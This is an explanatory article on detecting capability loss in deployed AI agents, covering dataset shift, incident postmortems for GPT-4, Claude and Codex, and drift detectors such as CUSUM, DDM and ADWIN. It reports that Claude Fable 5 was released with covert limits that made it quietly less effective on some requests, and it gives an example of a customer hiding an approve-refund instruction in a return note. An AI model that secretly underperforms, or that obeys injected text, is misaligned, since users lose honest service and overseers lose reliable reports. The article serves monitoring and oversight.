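# Detecting capability loss in deployed AI agents

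## What it means for a deployed agent to lose capability

Many companies now use AI agents for routine work such as answering customers, changing bookings, and writing and testing code. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over several steps, together with the software that runs it. An agent that worked well at release can perform worse months later, even though the service seems to be working normally. It still replies quickly and in good English, and no error message appears. The causes include a new company rule that nobody passed on to the agent, a fault in the machines that compute its answers, and customers who have learned how to fool it.

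### An agent that handles refunds

An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a water bottle leaks and asks for a refund. The agent finds the customer's account, looks up the order in a database and finds the delivery date. It checks the request against the shop's written policy, which allows returns within 30 days of delivery. Then it asks the customer to confirm, calls the refund tool and reports the amount.

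The language model in this arrangement only reads and writes text. The software around it, called the harness, consists of the system prompt (standing instructions, here including the policy), the tool definitions, the memory, the code that controls how much of a long conversation the model receives, and the default settings.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents of this kind in a mock shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders, where a second language model plays the customer. The agent scores 1 on a task if it leaves the database in the single correct final state and its replies contain the facts the customer needed. Otherwise it scores 0. The average over many tasks is a success rate. An agent's capability is the success rate it can reach on a defined class of tasks under stated conditions, and capability loss is a fall in that rate after deployment, whatever the cause.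 Even this strict scoring misses some errors. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that sends a refund without asking for confirmation breaks the policy but can still score 1.

Now suppose the customer writes on day 40. The agent should refuse, but it miscounts the days and calls the refund tool. This mistake produces an error only if the tool checks the refund deadline. In *τ-bench*, some rules are in the tool's code, so using a payment method that does not belong to the customer produces an error. Other rules are only in the policy text, and the airline version includes a warning to the agent that the tool will not check whether a cancellation is allowed. If the shop's 30-day rule is also only in the text, the refund goes through, the database records a valid entry, and the customer gets a confirmation.

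System metrics would not reveal the problem here. They measure the running service, such as its uptime, latency (the time to reply), error codes and token use (the amount of text the model processes). According to *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the software that serves language models, a request usually counts as a success if it returns HTTP 200, the web's code for "OK", within the time limit. If a relay between customer and model drops the message in which the customer corrects the order number, the model answers fluently about the wrong order, and the dashboard still records the request as a success.

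Official and vendor guidance makes the same distinction. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, separates functionality monitoring (whether the system still works as intended) from operational monitoring (whether it keeps up a consistent service). The cloud provider Amazon Web Services calls latency and error rate "necessary but not sufficient" in *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*.

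*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in Wu's own personal-assistant agent. In one of them, a logging bug stored an error page where the agent expected news. The model turned it into a report on a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened, and the agent delivered this as a routine digest. The failures stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of them. Wu included only incidents in which every automated check had stayed green for a time, so the study cannot show how often such checks miss a failure. It also covers only one system, and the system's operators classified the failures themselves.

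### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Statisticians had a vocabulary for changing conditions long before language-model agents existed. In it, X is the input, here the customer's request and the order record, and Y is the correct output, which is to refund, refuse, or pass the case to staff. P(X) describes which requests arrive and how often, P(Y) describes how often each outcome is correct, and P(Y|X) describes which outcome is correct for a given request.

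Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while the correct output for each input stays the same. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) credits the notion to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. Suppose the refund agent succeeds on 95% of requests about one item and on 60% of requests that bundle several demands. If 80% of requests are about one item, its overall success rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. After the holidays, customers return gifts in batches, so the mix shifts to half and half and the overall rate drops to 77.5%, even though the agent handles each type as well as before. This is a capability loss for the class "the requests this shop receives" but not for "requests about one item", so anyone who reports a loss has to say which class of tasks they mean.

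Label shift, also called prior probability shift or target shift, is a change in how often each outcome occurs, P(Y), while the inputs that go with each outcome look the same as before. For example, when a customer claims that a parcel never arrived, a refund is correct if the parcel is really lost. If a new courier loses more parcels, the share of honest claims might rise from 50% to 80%, while honest and dishonest claims each read the same as before.

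The change still matters because some records are ambiguous. If 20% of honest claims and 40% of dishonest ones have an unclear tracking record, a claim with such a record was honest one time in three when half of all claims were honest. Now that 80% of claims are honest, it is honest two times in three. Paying is therefore now a better decision than refusing, even though the rules are the same.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the correct output for a given input changes. It can happen without a change in P(X). If the shop cuts its return window from 30 days to 14, a refund request on day 20 reads the same as before, but the agent should now refuse it. If the shop forgets to update the system prompt, the agent will keep granting these refunds. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in loan policy as a common example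 of concept drift.

These kinds of drift overlap more than their definitions suggest. In the courier example, a change in P(Y) also altered P(Y|X), and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that this can happen with label shift in general. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows that one case can meet the definitions of both covariate shift and label shift unless the definitions rule it out. The distinctions are still useful because the repairs differ. A changed rule calls for a new system prompt, while a changed mix of requests may call for better handling of the hard ones. AWS warns that teams that confuse the kinds of drift fix the wrong thing.

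### Why an agent with frozen weights can get worse

A model's weights are the numbers that training has set, and ordinary use does not alter them. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* describes such models as static without human intervention. It seems to follow that an agent nobody retrains cannot decline. The mistake shows up when one writes the success rate out:

success rate = sum over all requests x of P(x) × s(x)

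Here s(x) is the chance that the agent's outcome on request x matches the correct one. Customers determine P(x). The weights, the harness, the tools and the rule that defines the correct outcome all affect s(x), so freezing the weights holds only one of these factors constant.

An experiment by Yao and colleagues illustrates how much the harness can matter. They removed the written policy from the system prompt and left the model unchanged. On the airline tasks, whose rules are intricate and arbitrary, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. On the retail tasks it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, apparently because the shop's rules are close to common sense. The model and scores are long out of date, but they show how a refund agent that had lost its entire policy might seem to work almost normally on everyday requests and fail mainly where the shop's rules depart from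 common sense.

Smaller changes to an agent's tools can do similar damage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests agents against changes that keep the meaning intact, such as reordered fields, new date formats and renamed parameters. A person would barely notice these changes, but they may cause an agent to misread a delivery date and get the return window wrong.

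The table lists the places where a change can enter, with one case for each.

| Where the change enters | Example with the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Weights | The provider puts a new model version behind the same name, and it skips the step of counting the days |
| Serving computation (the chips and code that turn weights into text) | A faulty chip occasionally produces a wrong digit in the refund amount |
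| Harness | An update shortens long conversations and cuts out the customer's corrected order number |
| Tools and data | The order database switches from month-first to day-first dates, so the agent reads 4 March as 3 April |
| Users and attackers | A customer hides an instruction to approve the refund in the text of a return note |
| Standard of correctness | The shop cuts the return window from 30 days to 14 |

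The last row covers the answer key as well as the rules. A test may mark a correct agent wrong because the test is faulty. Yao and colleagues reviewed 40 failed retail tasks by hand and found that 4 of the failures came from typos or ambiguities in the task. According to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, the original still contains unsolvable tasks and tasks without a stable right answer, even after revision. If someone corrects a faulty answer key between two measurements, an unchanged agent's score shifts.

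### Style, refusals and product decisions

A change in an agent's style can seem like a decline even when the agent has lost no capability. For example, an agent that handles refunds may start to write shorter, less friendly replies while still paying the same refunds to the same people, so its success rate doesn't change. But the new style is harmful if another program reads the replies and expects the old format.

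Refusals are harder to classify. If the agent starts passing simple refunds to staff, its success rate falls even though it can still do the task. But the shop may have ordered this, for instance by requiring a person to approve every refund above $100. Passing those refunds to staff is then the correct outcome, and a test would show a loss only if its answer key were outdated.

A 2023 dispute over GPT-4 shows how complicated it is to define capability loss. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of the model. On 1,000 questions asking whether a number is prime, half of which used primes, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version no longer worked through the steps the prompt asked for. It answered that nearly every number was not prime.

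*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* criticised an earlier edition of the study, which tested the model only on prime numbers. The essay added 500 composites and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". It concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that there was no evidence of a loss of capability.

The later, balanced figures are probably consistent with the essay, because the two tests used different composites. The essay used only numbers with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where more than half of all composites are even. The March version could probably spot the easy composites and guessed on the rest, which would explain why it scored 84% rather than the 50% a model would get by always saying "prime".

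The essay's distinction between capability and behaviour is also about the model alone. If capability means a success rate under stated conditions, it is a property of the whole agent, including the prompt. A business that relied on that prompt had an agent that got worse in June, even if a different prompt would have restored the old performance.

Users are badly placed to tell a change in behaviour from a loss of capability. As the essay acknowledges, both can hurt them in much the same way, because a routine that used to work stops working. Users also seldom learn what the provider has changed. Willison (2023), who was sceptical that GPT-4 had declined, thought it more likely that people were noticing flaws as the novelty wore off, but he also complained about the lack of release notes.

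Individual users also see very few cases. If a customer requests two refunds a year, an agent with a 90% success rate will handle both correctly 81% of the time, and one whose rate has fallen to 80% will do so 64% of the time. Two requests are too few to tell these agents apart. So when many users complain, as users of Anthropic's Claude models did in 2025, their complaints are a reason to measure performance but do not by themselves establish what happened.

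### False alarms, delay and power

Chance also affects measurement, because agents vary from one run to the next. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in *τ-bench* on a single try, but its probability of solving the same task in all eight of eight tries was below 25%. Rabanser and colleagues treat this consistency as separate from the average. An agent with a 50% success rate may always solve the same half of its tasks, or it may have a 50% chance of solving each one. Either agent can score poorly on a given day by chance.

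Any rule for raising an alarm, from a simple threshold to a statistical drift detector for streams of data, is sometimes wrong. A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed. Power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size. Detection delay is the time, or the number of tasks, between the change and the alarm.

Suppose the shop checks 50 refund cases a day against verified answers, and the healthy agent gets 90% right, failing 5 a day on average. If the alarm is set to go off at 9 or more failures, chance alone will trigger it about once every 17 days. If the agent's accuracy falls to 80%, each day's check has a 69% chance of catching the drop, so the alarm comes after about a day and a half on average.

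Staff who chase a false alarm every two or three weeks soon stop looking, so the shop raises the threshold to 12. False alarms become rare, about one in 310 days. But the daily power drops to 29% and the average delay grows to three and a half days, during which the agent goes on making twice as many mistakes as before. (These figures assume that the cases are independent of one another and that the agent falls to 80% at once. A slow slide would take longer to show.)

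With a fixed number of cases and a rule of this type, the shop can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other. Checking more cases reduces both. With 200 cases a day and a threshold of 32 failures, false alarms occur on fewer than one day in a hundred, and one day's check catches the same fall more than nine times in ten. But someone has to establish the right outcome for each of those 200 cases, and Rao and colleagues list the lack of good reference answers among the main barriers to monitoring whether a deployed system still works.

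## Documented cases of capability loss after deployment

The most detailed evidence comes from the companies that run the agents. Anthropic has published two accounts of faults in its Claude models and its coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI has published one about its coding agent, Codex. Both companies began investigating because users complained. The earlier dispute over GPT-4, in 2023, involved more than prime numbers.

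### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

Chen and colleagues also ran two tests that are closer to the work of an agent. In one, they gave 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, to each version of GPT-4 and sent the replies straight to the site's automatic judge. The March version passed 52% and the June version 10%. The prompt had asked for code only, but the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the judge could not run the result. After the researchers removed the extra text, the June version passed 70% and the March version still passed 52%. A program that ran the replies unedited would therefore have lost most of its success rate, even though the model had become better at writing code.

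The score rose in the other test. A simple agent searched Wikipedia to answer questions that require several facts. Its answers exactly matched the correct ones in 1.2% of cases with the March version of GPT-4 and in 37.8% with the June version. In one example, the March version found the right answer but did not write it in the format the harness required, so the harness returned an error.

Both results fit the argument in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) that a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, a long and expensive stage that companies never repeat for the largest models. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and it affects which of those capabilities the model shows in response to a given prompt.

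A third result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less well. Chen and colleagues also asked how many "happy numbers" lie in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step work, accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June, when the model usually answered that there was exactly one. On prime numbers, Narayanan and Kapoor had found that the models mostly only appeared to do the steps. On happy numbers, the March version seems to have actually done them, because it scored only 27.0% without them. The June version may still have been able to do the work with a different prompt.

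A small drop in average accuracy can also hide larger changes in individual answers. Between two versions of GPT-4, accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of the answers changed. The newer version corrected some of the older version's mistakes and made new ones.

### Six faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers three faults from August and September 2025. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers three more. Anthropic gives exact dates for when each fault began and was fixed, but mostly rough dates for when it was detected.

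| Fault | Start | Detection | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Investigation that began in late August | 4 September; complete on all platforms by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | Same investigation | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August 2025 (Anthropic gives both) | Same investigation, first in the model Haiku 3.5 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |
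| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | Complaints soon after the change | 7 April |
| Erased reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause | 10 April |
| Length limit on replies | 16 April 2026 | Further tests during the investigation | 20 April |

### The faults of August and September 2025

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. The complaints grew more frequent over the month, and the company opened an investigation that uncovered three separate bugs.

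The routing error sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version with a much larger context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. After one request went to a wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted never exceeded 0.18%.

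The output corruption came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that should almost never appear in the context. Some people who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some generated code contained obvious syntax errors.

The compiler bug was harder to find. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random from the likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround.

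A difference in precision caused that older problem. The model computed its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. Two steps that should have identified the same token as the most probable could then give different results, causing the most probable token to be dropped.

In August 2025, Anthropic rewrote this code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a different bug, in a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable tokens. For some model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), the shortcut returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed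 the change. It also reversed the change in Sonnet 4, although it could not reproduce the bug there. It later replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation.

Anthropic's usual checks had missed all of this. They consisted of benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. The company gives several reasons. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a fault in one step may not change the final result. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, which seemed routine.

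### How an average dilutes a fault

The small share of misrouted requests is probably another reason why the evaluations showed so little. If a share f of all requests loses d percentage points of success, the overall success rate falls by

f × d

A fault in 0.8% of requests could lower the average by at most 0.8 points, even if every misrouted request had failed completely. In a test of 1,000 tasks with a success rate of about 90%, chance alone typically moves the result by about one point.

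Anthropic gives no figure for d, so the table assumes that the misrouted requests succeeded 60% of the time instead of 90%. It shows how many tasks a tester would need in each of two tests, one before the fault began and one after, for an 80% chance of detecting the loss. It also assumes that the two tests use different, independent tasks and that the risk of a false alarm is 5%.

| What the tester measures | Fall in the success rate | Tasks needed in each test |
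|---|---|---|
| All requests, with 0.8% misrouted | 0.24 points | about 250,000 |
| All requests, with 16% misrouted | 4.8 points | about 740 |
| Only requests on the wrong servers | 30 points | about 30 |

The average therefore hides a fault that would be obvious if the right servers were tested separately, but nobody knows in advance which servers those are. The 740 tasks would also have had to run during the worst hour. Repeating identical tasks before and after usually reduces the number of tasks needed, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

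This assumes that the test tasks go through the same servers as customers' requests. If they never reach a faulty server, f is zero for them and a larger test does not help. That may have been part of Anthropic's problem, because it promised in response to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and named the routing error as the kind of fault this should catch.

Dilution also helps explain why the complaints were confusing. Most users got normal service, while a few were stuck on a bad server and repeatedly got poor answers.

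### The faults of March and April 2026

The 2026 faults were in the software around the model. They affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API that developers use to call the models directly.

The first change lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from "high" to "medium". Anthropic made the change because the model sometimes thought for so long at "high" that the program appeared frozen. Its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits on most tasks at "medium", and it judged the loss acceptable. Monitoring latency alone would have shown only an improvement, but users told the company that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices about the setting, but most people stayed on the default, and after 34 days it reversed the decision.

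The erased reasoning was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning only once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, the software deleted it again on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

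The faulty code had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which a test that runs without a break would not create. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company. When Anthropic later ran its automatic code reviewer on the faulty changes, the reviewer found the bug when it used the newer model Opus 4.7 and had the necessary surrounding code, but not when it used Opus 4.6.

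This bug did show up in the system metrics. Anthropic's servers keep a cache of text they have already processed, so the next request in a conversation takes less computation. The repeated deletions caused requests to miss the cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers reported reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. A rise in cache misses soon after a release is therefore a reason to check that release.

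Anthropic added the length limit to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. It told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no loss on the evaluations it had chosen. During the investigation, it removed lines of the system prompt to measure the effect of each (called ablation) and used a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the drop might be chance.

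Because the three changes reached different users at different times, together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems. It has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to release risky changes gradually.

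### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI received a similar wave of complaints after it launched a new model for Codex on 15 September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), neither its main product metrics nor its employees' use immediately showed a decline. The company still assigned a team of engineers to investigate full time for a week. It moved all its employees to the same setup as customers and changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had handled the conversation.

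The team did not find one large fault that would explain a steady decline. It found several smaller problems:

- **Older hardware.** Evaluations on each type of hardware showed slightly worse results on some older machines, and a statistical analysis of which users kept coming back gave this some support. OpenAI removed the machines.
- **Compaction.** When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex has the model summarise it and start again from the summary. Evaluations confirmed that performance gets worse with each such compaction in a session, and a growing share of sessions used it.
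- **A sampling bug.** A fault in the way OpenAI restricted the model's choice of tokens made some answers switch language in mid-sentence. OpenAI put the share of affected sessions at under 0.25%.

The hardware result is a practical answer to dilution, since the team tested each type of machine separately instead of relying on one average.

Users also complained that tasks took longer, although OpenAI's measurements showed that latency had improved overall. In a few of the reported sessions, the model had retried tasks with longer and longer time limits, so the whole job could take longer even when each part of the service responded quickly.

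The investigation missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the developer johnzfitch, reports that a security measure in a version released on 1 October 2025 deleted certain settings before Codex started. Programs that Codex ran for some users then could not find their fast mathematics or graphics-chip libraries, and often switched to slower methods without an error message. In one benchmark, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.7 seconds. Johnzfitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the faulty release.

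OpenAI had evaluated every version of the Codex program from 0.40 onwards, including 0.43, which introduced the fault. The evaluations probably ran on machines that did not depend on the deleted settings. The speed figures are johnzfitch's own and apply only to certain setups. A slower calculation is a loss of capability only if it makes the task fail or run out of time. Still, the case shows that a small group of users can have a severe problem even when there is "no large issue on average".

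### Complaints about models that have not changed

People may sometimes complain of capability loss when there is no fault. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models without knowing which models they are. Voters can prefer one answer, declare a tie or say that both are bad. All the votes studied were on pairs of models whose versions were fixed.

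For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average level of 17.1%. The share also rose among repeat voters, so a shift towards harsher voters cannot fully explain the increase. The rise remained when the researchers controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. In 2024, the stronger model in each pair kept winning about as often as before. People had apparently raised their standards as better models came out.

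The study is limited as evidence about agents because it covers chat answers, its data end in August 2024, and the researchers tracked voters by network address, which several people can share. Still, complaints about an unchanged product may rise each month. A rise of under two points a month is too slow to explain a jump within a day, such as the one Anthropic saw on 29 August 2025, so a sudden increase in complaints is better evidence of a fault than a gradual one.

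The researchers also corrected for rising standards by subtracting the monthly trend in votes on other unchanged models. This shrank the average rise for a given model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company could similarly ask people to judge its current agent alongside an old, unchanged one. If only the current agent's ratings fall, rising standards are an unlikely explanation.

Short public notices from providers may not show whether a model has lost capability. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI opened an incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* and wrote in the first entry only that it was investigating a potential issue with three API services. "Degraded performance" can mean slow replies or errors as well as worse answers.

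### Deliberate limits in Claude Fable 5

A provider can also deliberately reduce what a model will do. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a hidden limit on its help with building advanced language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording from the system card, Anthropic's description of the model's tests and safeguards. According to the card, the limits would not be visible to the user. The model would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals as it ran, or training a small set of additional weights.

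Anthropic said it imposed the limits because it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Researchers objected strongly. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), they considered the covert limits a breach of the basic expectation that a tool either does what a person asks or tells them that it won't. Anthropic apologised within about a day and promised to make the limits visible. The corrected 11 June version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard that passes such requests to an older Opus model instead.

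An outside test would have had little chance of finding the original limit. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, so even total failure on those requests would have lowered the overall success rate by only 0.03 percentage points. But the company expected this traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all of it came from 0.1% of organisations, and they sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would have affected about 30% of their requests. A laboratory in that group might have noticed that its agent did certain jobs badly, but it could easily have concluded that the model was simply not good enough.

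The limit was there from the first day, so this was not strictly a capability loss after deployment. But a provider can introduce or tighten such a limit later without changing the model's name or main weights. Anthropic warned that the visible safeguards might block harmless requests more often while it refined them. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a score measured with the safeguards on can become outdated because Anthropic can adjust them at any time, while a score measured without them applies to a version that the public cannot use.

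## Drift detectors that watch the error rate

In most of the cases above, users noticed the loss before the company could confirm it. A company that knows which tasks its agent got right can watch the error rate directly. It records each task as 0 (right) or 1 (wrong), and a drift detector raises an alarm when errors become more frequent. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, calls detectors of this type the largest category of drift detectors.

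In the examples below, the refund agent normally gets 20% of its tasks wrong, and a change raises this to 30%. The examples assume that someone checks every outcome immediately and that the tasks are independent. Neither assumption is realistic for most agents, but they make the methods easier to understand.

### CUSUM and Page-Hinkley

The statistician E. S. Page published CUSUM (short for cumulative sum) in 1954 for industrial inspection. *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods* (2017) gives its update rule as

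g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + x_t − δ)

with an alarm when g_t > λ. Here g_t is the score after task t, and x_t is a measurement that averages zero as long as nothing has changed. For the refund agent, x_t can be the outcome (0 or 1) minus the normal error rate of 0.20. The allowance δ makes the score sink back after small fluctuations. A lower δ detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms. λ is the alarm threshold. Because the score can't fall below zero, a long run of good results doesn't build up credit that would hide later errors.

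With δ = 0.05, each wrong outcome adds 0.75 to the score and each right one subtracts 0.25. At an error rate of 20%, the score falls by 0.05 per task on average, so it stays near zero. At 30%, it rises by 0.05 per task on average. The table shows average results for two thresholds, assuming the score is at zero when the error rate changes.

| Threshold λ | Tasks until a false alarm | Tasks until the alarm after a change to 30% |
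|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 650 | about 74 |
| 10 | about 13,000 | about 172 |

Doubling the threshold makes the delay a little more than twice as long, but makes false alarms twenty times rarer.

CUSUM works this well here because the shop knows the normal error rate. Page-Hinkley, a variant of CUSUM, estimates it from the data. As *Autoregressive based Drift Detection Method* (2022) describes it, the detector uses the observed values and their mean up to the current moment. In its usual form, with x_t now the plain outcome and x̄_t the mean so far, the rule is

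m_t = m_{t−1} + x_t − x̄_t − δ

with an alarm when m_t exceeds its lowest value so far by more than λ. Subtracting the lowest value does the same job as CUSUM's floor at zero, and δ and λ have the same roles as before.

The weakness is that new errors also raise the mean. After 1,000 tasks at a 20% error rate and another 1,000 at 30%, the mean is 25%, so with δ = 0.05, a 30% error rate no longer increases the score. If errors arrive at exactly their average rate, the score peaks at about 19 and then falls. A threshold of 20 would therefore detect this change only if random variation pushed the score higher.

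### DDM and the refund agent

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) dates from 2004. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, designed it for a model that keeps learning and finds out after each decision whether it was right. After i tasks, p_i is the share of errors so far, and its standard deviation is

s_i = √(p_i × (1 − p_i) / i)

DDM stores both values from the moment when their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It then applies two limits:

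- **Warning:** p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min
- **Drift:** p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

Gama and colleagues associate the warning limit with a confidence level of 95% and the drift limit with 99%. When the error rate reaches the warning limit, the system starts collecting examples. If the error rate then reaches the drift limit, the system trains a new model on those examples. This last step doesn't apply to an agent with frozen weights, so for its operators the alarm is only a reason to investigate.

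After 1,000 tasks at 20% error, the refund agent has p = 0.20 and s = √(0.20 × 0.80 / 1,000) = 0.0126. The drift limit is therefore 0.20 + 3 × 0.0126 = 0.238, or 23.8%. Now the error rate rises to 30%. After k more tasks, the expected share of errors is

p = (200 + 0.30 × k) / (1,000 + k)

The warning comes about 153 tasks after the change and the drift alarm after about 363. At the alarm, p is 22.7% and s is 1.1 points, which together reach 23.8%. p alone would take about 612 tasks to reach that level. By the time of the alarm, the agent has made 109 errors since the change, instead of the 73 it would normally have made.

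The delay is long because DDM averages over everything since the start (or since the last drift). After 363 new tasks, the 1,000 old ones still make up 73% of the average. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) notes that DDM can become insensitive over long periods for this reason. A longer record lowers the drift limit, but not by enough to make up for the added weight of old tasks.

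DDM can also be too sensitive. If the agent makes only 4 errors in its first 50 tasks, the drift limit is 19.5%. That is below the agent's true error rate, so a false alarm is almost certain once the average returns to normal. The probability of 4 or fewer errors in the first 50 tasks is about 2%. A single dataset without alarms is weak evidence of how often false alarms occur, although Gama and colleagues took DDM's lack of alarms on census data from a single point in time as evidence of robustness.

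### ADWIN

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, wanted to spare users from guessing how far back a detector should look. Their method, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent outcomes and tries different ways of splitting it into an older part with n₀ outcomes and a newer part with n₁. If the two averages differ by at least a limit ε_cut, ADWIN drops the oldest outcomes, which counts as an alarm. Otherwise the window keeps growing. The limit is

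ε_cut = √( ln(4n / δ) / (2m) ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The value of m depends mostly on the size of the smaller part, so a few new outcomes can trigger an alarm only if they differ greatly from the old ones. The parameter δ is the accepted risk of a false alarm at each step. Dividing it by n accounts for the many possible splits.

The next table compares the delays of DDM and ADWIN on the expected path, with δ = 5% for ADWIN.

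| Tasks at 20% error before the change | DDM's delay | ADWIN's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 360 tasks | about 1,580 tasks |
| 10,000 | about 880 | about 730 |
| 100,000 | about 2,600 | about 800 |

ADWIN is slow at first because its limit is cautious enough to hold for any distribution of outcomes between 0 and 1. Bifet and Gavaldà give a tighter limit that takes the variance into account, which shortens the delay. A long record doesn't slow ADWIN down much, because the detector compares new outcomes with old ones instead of mixing them. It also reacts to improvements, so staff have to check which way the error rate moved.

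### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

ADWIN limits the chance of a false alarm at each step separately, but an agent may go through thousands of steps, and the chance of at least one false alarm can grow with each of them. Repeating any ordinary statistical test has the same effect. If a shop tests each day's new cases with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 normal days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

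Testing all cases so far, instead of only the new ones, slows this growth but doesn't stop it. The average keeps moving by chance, and with enough checks it will cross any limit set at a fixed number of standard deviations. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with random streams and an ordinary confidence bound that should fail 10% of the time. The bound kept to that rate when they checked each stream once, but when they checked repeatedly as the data came in, the share of streams on which it had failed at least once soon rose well above 10%.

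One remedy is to divide the permitted risk of a false alarm among all the tests. If each test gets half the risk of the one before, the total never exceeds 10%, but the twentieth test has only about a one in ten million chance of a false alarm and can hardly detect anything. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that reducing the risk more slowly works better but still loses power, because it ignores how much successive tests overlap.

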